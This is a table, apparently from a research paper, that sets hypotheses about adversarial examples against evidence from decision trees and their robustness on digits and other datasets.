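| Local linearity is necessary | Trees have no nearby adversarial examples | False on digits, where exact search found very short distances |
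| Small effects add up over a distance | Distance rises gradually as the attacker loses features | Stumps were more fragile than deeper trees on three image tasks, but single trees are fragile too; no published freezing test |
| A large derivative at the input is necessary | No vulnerability, and no difference between natural and robust trees | False; exact distances differ by a factor of 24 on ten digits |
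| The score changes a lot over a short distance | Fragility where large jumps, or many small ones, lie near the data | True almost by definition; thresholds on digits cluster near common pixel values |
| Extreme non-linearity creates pockets of error | Frequent swings in the score near ordinary inputs | 177 glitches against 5,440 robustness violations, though only swings along one feature count |
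| Boundary tilting | Greater fragility when features with little variation separate the classes | Fits how ordinary and robust splitting work; no direct test |
| Non-robust features | Robust training costs accuracy where small differences are informative | Fits cod-rna; on digits, moving the thresholds was probably enough |
| One cause shared with neural networks | Trees and networks make the same mistakes on the same altered inputs | Many examples transfer to trees, but large changes may fool a tree in any direction |
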